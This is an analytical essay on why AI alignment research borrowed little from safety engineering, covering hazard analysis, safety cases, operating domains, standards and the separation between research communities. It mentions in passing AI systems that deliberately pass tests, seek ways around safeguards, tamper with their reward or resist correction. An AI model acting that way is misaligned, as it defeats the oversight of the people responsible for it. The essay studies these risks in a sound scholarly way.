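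Anthropic has also loosened the link between its risk assessments and its decisions. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that version 3 of its policy abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company now reports on risk more regularly, but a weak safety argument has less direct influence on its decisions.

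Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents involving misaligned models. Safety engineers have also long learned from accidents, but they developed hazard analysis and safety cases so that they could act before one happened.

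## What kept other ideas out of alignment research?

By 2026 alignment researchers had adapted the safety case and some hazard analysis, but had left out much of the surrounding practice, such as shared integrity levels, a stated operating domain and assessors who could refuse approval.

People rarely write down why they did not use a method. Alignment researchers gave some reasons at the time, while critics and later researchers inferred others. We can test any of these reasons by asking what else would have happened if it were right.

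### Did the problems differ too much?

Most engineering methods assume that machines fail by accident, but a capable AI might deliberately pass its tests and look for ways around its safeguards. Alignment researchers gave this reason at the time, for example when Muehlhauser contrasted AGI with self-driving cars in 2014.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) made the related claim that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. Their preferred definition of AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They compared it with a narrower definition that includes only research applying the distinctive methods of safety engineering. The narrower one would exclude theoretical work on whether AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals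 to license models according to the computing power used to train them. Funders and governments that followed the narrower definition would neglect such work, and companies could ignore it while claiming to care about safety.

This is a good argument against limiting the field to engineering, but it does not show that engineering methods fail on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguished the view they opposed from the weaker claim that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. They also accepted that much existing work fits an engineering approach. For example, research on distribution shift improves the reliability of components, and research on badly specified rewards identifies hazards.

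Computer security has long dealt with intelligent opponents, so the claim that agents have no analogue is also too strong. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explained that safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system, while security engineers protect the system from hostile people or conditions outside it. An AI that resisted correction would concern both fields, since the opponent would be the system itself. That combination is unusual, but Khlaaf noted that engineers can already treat a security threat as one kind of hazard within a wider safety analysis.

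The literature review *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives some idea of how far the problems overlap. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after screening. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, such as agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. They concluded that AI safety research naturally extends older work on the safety of technology.

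Their figures show only that the two fields published on similar problems. The review did not measure whether either field borrowed methods from the other. Its search would have found a paper on robust image classification even if the paper's authors had no interest in alignment. The review left out most preprints and the online forums where alignment researchers published much of their work. It also excluded papers that applied only to a very specific field, which probably removed much of safety engineering, because engineers usually work on one kind of system at a time.

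The difference in problems accounts well for MIRI's doubts about monitors and inspections, but poorly for the neglect of other safety methods. If it had been the main barrier, alignment researchers would have rejected only the methods that a deceptive AI could defeat. They also mostly left out hazard logs, independent assessors and a common scale of severity. A deceptive model might pass a behavioural test, but it would find it much harder to stop its developers from adopting those practices. Some of the problems alignment researchers studied didn't involve deception at all. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could break a vase without deceiving anyone, and an ordinary hazard analysis would have suited it.

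### No specification, operating domain or accident record

A safety engineer normally assesses a system for a particular use, such as braking on public roads. Khlaaf argued that the risks of a general-purpose language model are intractable to evaluate because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and no industry has a standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

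*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that developers may discover what a model can do only after they release it. A list of hazards that looked complete at release could therefore soon be out of date. Traditional safety cases, however, assume that engineers have a precise specification and can find hazards systematically.

Khlaaf named two further obstacles. Engineers struggle to set a tolerable level of risk when they cannot estimate how often new and unpredictable failures will occur. And many of the techniques that give them confidence in ordinary software, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not transfer to learned models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. In 2025 the National Academies also judged that it was not feasible to scale up existing verification methods to give meaningful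 safety guarantees for foundation models, which are very large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

Khlaaf proposed defining an operating domain for general-purpose models by assessing each intended use separately. Developers would describe the application, the people involved, how harm could occur, the protected groups it might affect and the assets at stake. The sample list has 17 applications, from law to conservation. In one example, the hazard is that a language model produces biased text that harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rated its severity as critical and its likelihood as occasional, meaning between one in 1,000 and one in ten. The same model might deserve a much lower rating in a spelling checker than in a recruitment tool.

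This would help a company that builds a model into one product. It would help less with a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, or against attackers, who have no reason to stay within the intended use. Khlaaf also left open how to estimate the likelihood of a harm, which risk ratings combine with its severity.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, went further and called "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Dobbe drew on Nancy Leveson's "curse of flexibility", the idea that because no physical material limits what software can do, developers keep adding functions and patches until nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe thought many safety-critical settings should use simpler models or other solutions instead. That advice is reasonable for a hospital choosing equipment, but it does not help anyone judge a general-purpose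 model that people already use.

Most of these arguments date from 2022 or later, although John Fox raised the problem of unforeseen hazards with MIRI in 2014. The history of the field also suggests that they are not a full explanation. The examples in "Concrete Problems" included a cleaning robot and a robot helicopter, whose developers could have defined an operating domain without much trouble. If the lack of an operating domain had been the main barrier, engineering methods should have been common in that early work and become rarer as models became more general. Instead, alignment researchers took up the safety case in 2024, when their models were more general than ever. Engineers working on pedestrian detectors also lacked a complete specification, and they responded by writing partial specifications and setting requirements for the data.

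The lack of an accident record is a better explanation for the early years. Standards depend heavily on experience with earlier systems, and there were no AGI accidents to investigate because AGI did not exist. But accidents with less capable AI were already happening, and researchers could have learned from those.

### Did the fields mean different things by safety?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) used such accidents to test the categories that alignment researchers had chosen. It compared three of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" with real cases. Its references stop in 2020, so it probably records an objection made at the time.

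| Problem in "Concrete Problems" | Real case | What the category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without causing disasters | Fatal crashes of an Uber test car and a Tesla on Autopilot | Managers who rarely checked on operators, and a driver who trusted the automation too much |
| Avoiding side effects | Netflix exposed customers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations | The company gained from the contest, while customers bore the loss of privacy |
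| Supervising work that is impractical to check often | A Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built on IBM's Watson | Privacy laws kept developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles |

In the Tesla crash in Florida in May 2016, the car failed to distinguish the white side of a lorry from the sky. The driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car had what AI researchers call safe interruptibility, meaning that a person can stop the system. This did not prevent the crash, because the driver was not ready to act.

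In 2018 US regulators approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the treatments that IBM's Watson recommended.

Raji and Dobbe concluded that alignment researchers paid too much attention to the developer's control over a system and too little to companies, users and everyone else the system affects. They overstated one piece of evidence when they described Uber's poor safety culture as the official cause of the Tempe crash, because the NTSB had treated Uber's failings only as contributing factors. They also chose the cases to fit the problems, so the cases show that the categories miss something important but not how often.

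Khlaaf traced the disagreement to the meaning of "safety". Alignment researchers generally ask whether a system pursues what people intend, which Khlaaf regarded as a question about requirements. A safety engineer also asks who could be hurt when the system does exactly what its owner wants. For example, a self-driving car might be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. It could do this every time and still endanger the drivers around it, so a separate safety requirement would forbid it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

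Khlaaf argued that good intentions do not reveal unexpected hazards, so someone has to look for them. This is a convincing answer to an alignment researcher who might say that a car with good values would care about other drivers. But engineers have not always followed Khlaaf's definition either. ISO 26262, for example, defines a hazard narrowly.

Khlaaf also objected to how AI developers used borrowed terms. In cybersecurity, red teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond to them. AI developers use the term for trying to make a model produce harmful outputs, which Khlaaf considered closer to stress testing. A customer who hears that a company has red-teamed its model may wrongly conclude that the company has tested its defences.

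Some researchers borrowed both the name and the method of failure modes and effects analysis, which is unsuitable for learned models. Engineers using it ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. It was designed for hardware parts that break at random and at measurable rates, whereas a learned model's failures come from its design and data, and may appear only when the model interacts with other parts of a system.

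Dobbe's main complaint was that AI safety researchers confuse safety with reliability. He was responding to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which 96 experts defined the safety of an AI system largely in terms of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe thought that a model could be reliable on its own, but that safety was a property of the whole system of people, organisations and machines. A very accurate facial recognition system is dangerous if its user wants to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aircraft are often wrong, but flying remains safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe had already argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe.

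If this narrow view of safety was the barrier, alignment researchers who borrowed an engineering method would have kept its technical parts and dropped the organisational ones. That is roughly what happened with the safety case, since Feakins and colleagues complained that early versions focused on tests of the finished model. The criticism is less accurate for recent work such as Anthropic's risk reports, which cover safeguards around the model as well as the model's own behaviour.

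Engineers also take a narrow view of safety. The National Academies limited their 2025 report to physical harm to people, property and the environment. They did not focus on chatbots, and they set aside the debate about AI safety as broader and less well defined, though they said it deserved urgent attention. The report therefore offers little help in assessing a chatbot that flatters a vulnerable user.

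These criticisms came from outside alignment research, some of them during the period. Neither the MIRI conversations nor "Concrete Problems" gives a different definition of safety as a reason for leaving out a method, so the claim that the definition influenced those decisions is an inference.

### Separate communities

Muehlhauser noticed this barrier early, describing two cultures of AI safety in one of MIRI's interviews. In 2025, the National Academies similarly found that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. Machine learning researchers tend to work on one component at a time and judge it by its average accuracy. The report gave 97.0% as the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and one error in a billion as a common target for safety-critical systems. George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania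 made the same comparison in the trade magazine Lab Manager.

An error rate of 3% is 30 million times larger than one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since the ImageNet figure is per image and aviation's target is per flight hour, but it shows how different the two groups' expectations are.

The groups also review work differently. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts the light peer review common in AI with the line-by-line scrutiny expected in high-reliability engineering. It describes AI as a field where researchers gain little from publishing negative results or sharp criticism. It recommends that an independent team assume each major safety claim is wrong and try to disprove it.

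The largest study of divisions within AI research is only indirect evidence on this question. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, a field that studies problems such as bias, privacy and accountability. They then examined co-authorship among authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Five or fewer steps of co-authorship connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs of authors, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

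Some of the other results are less striking than they look. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, which Roytburg and Miller took as a sign that contact depended on a few people. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were random, so most of the effect came from the general shape of the network. About half of the authors with at least two papers also had work matching keywords from both fields.

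More importantly, the study did not include safety engineering. None of the 12 conferences specialises in it, and neither "hazard analysis" nor "safety case" was among the keywords. Roytburg and Miller measured a division between two groups of AI researchers, and nobody seems to have done the same for alignment researchers and safety engineers. Counting co-authorships would also miss cases where researchers read and used each other's work, as Salay and colleagues did when they cited "Concrete Problems".

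Research on certification offers better evidence about habits. For *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), Tambon, Laberge and colleagues searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020, with an emphasis on transport. They selected 217 papers from 13,464 search results and a few others found through references. Only 14 proposed a way to certify a whole system. Most of the others dealt with a single property, such as robustness or explainability.

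The experiments mostly used MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, popular collections of handwritten digits and everyday images. Only about a fifth of the datasets came from aviation or driving. About 60% of the papers came from universities alone, and about 32% were collaborations between universities and companies. Even researchers whose work was relevant to certification had largely kept the habits of machine learning research. But the review excluded workshop and position papers, so it may have missed some work that brought the fields together at meetings such as WAISE.

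Separate funding probably reinforced these habits. Canada's research council and aerospace companies, including Thales and Bombardier, paid for the review by Tambon and colleagues, while much alignment research depended on philanthropy. There was some overlap, since the National Academies wrote their report under a contract with Open Philanthropy, a major funder of alignment research, but that was long after the decisions of 2013 to 2016.

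The price of standards is a weaker explanation, and there is no good evidence that it put alignment researchers off. Standards bodies sell documents such as ISO 26262 and DO-178C, which is inconvenient for anyone outside the industry. But Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* is free to read online, as are AMLAS and many FAA documents.

If separation between the fields was the barrier, methods should have moved when people did, and this happened in at least one clear case. Khlaaf, who had worked on safety assurance with Bloomfield, worked with researchers at OpenAI in 2022 to adapt a US military standard for hazard analysis to language models that write code. Khlaaf later found this first attempt too general to guide developers across many applications.

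The best evidence against lack of contact as the explanation comes from MIRI's interviews. Its staff talked to several specialists in safety-critical systems, but MIRI still chose mathematical theory and did not borrow from their field.

Experts who do meet may also disagree about what counts as evidence. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found that experts from different disciplines agreed that the field needed more research on AI's effects on people, but disagreed about which methods produced valid results.

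### Were the standards too slow?

In 2016, there was no safety standard for machine learning that alignment researchers could have copied. In 2021, Tambon and colleagues reported that no published standard dealt specifically with certifying machine learning. ISO's technical report on AI in safety functions was still under development then and did not appear until 2024. Aviation's ED-324 is still a draft.

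Rushby said in 2009 that standards work less well in fast-moving fields, but he was discussing aircraft that adapt in flight. Applying that claim to alignment research is a later inference.

Delays in writing new standards cannot explain why alignment researchers passed over methods that already existed. Leveson's hazard analysis and the general standard IEC 61508 were both available before "Concrete Problems" appeared. If delays were the obstacle, methods that needed no new standard should have reached alignment research first. The success of the safety case partly fits this prediction, because a developer can write one without waiting for a committee. But Britain's nuclear industry had introduced safety cases by 1965, and alignment researchers did not take them up widely until 2024.

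Standards bodies can work fairly quickly. UL 4600 appeared only two years after the conversations that led to it, partly because writing it did not require agreement on a technology or a pass mark.

Dobbe worried that standards might be too limited even if they arrived on time. The European Union's AI Act relies on product safety standards, which mostly prescribe technical measures. Dobbe cited a campaign group's finding that the technology industry dominates the European committees that write these standards. He also warned that large AI companies would benefit from a single standard that certified a general-purpose system for almost any use. The National Academies pointed out that general rules for machine learning also have to fit the established rules of each industry. If a hospital and a bank bought the same certified model, each would still have to work out what harm the model's mistakes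 could do there.
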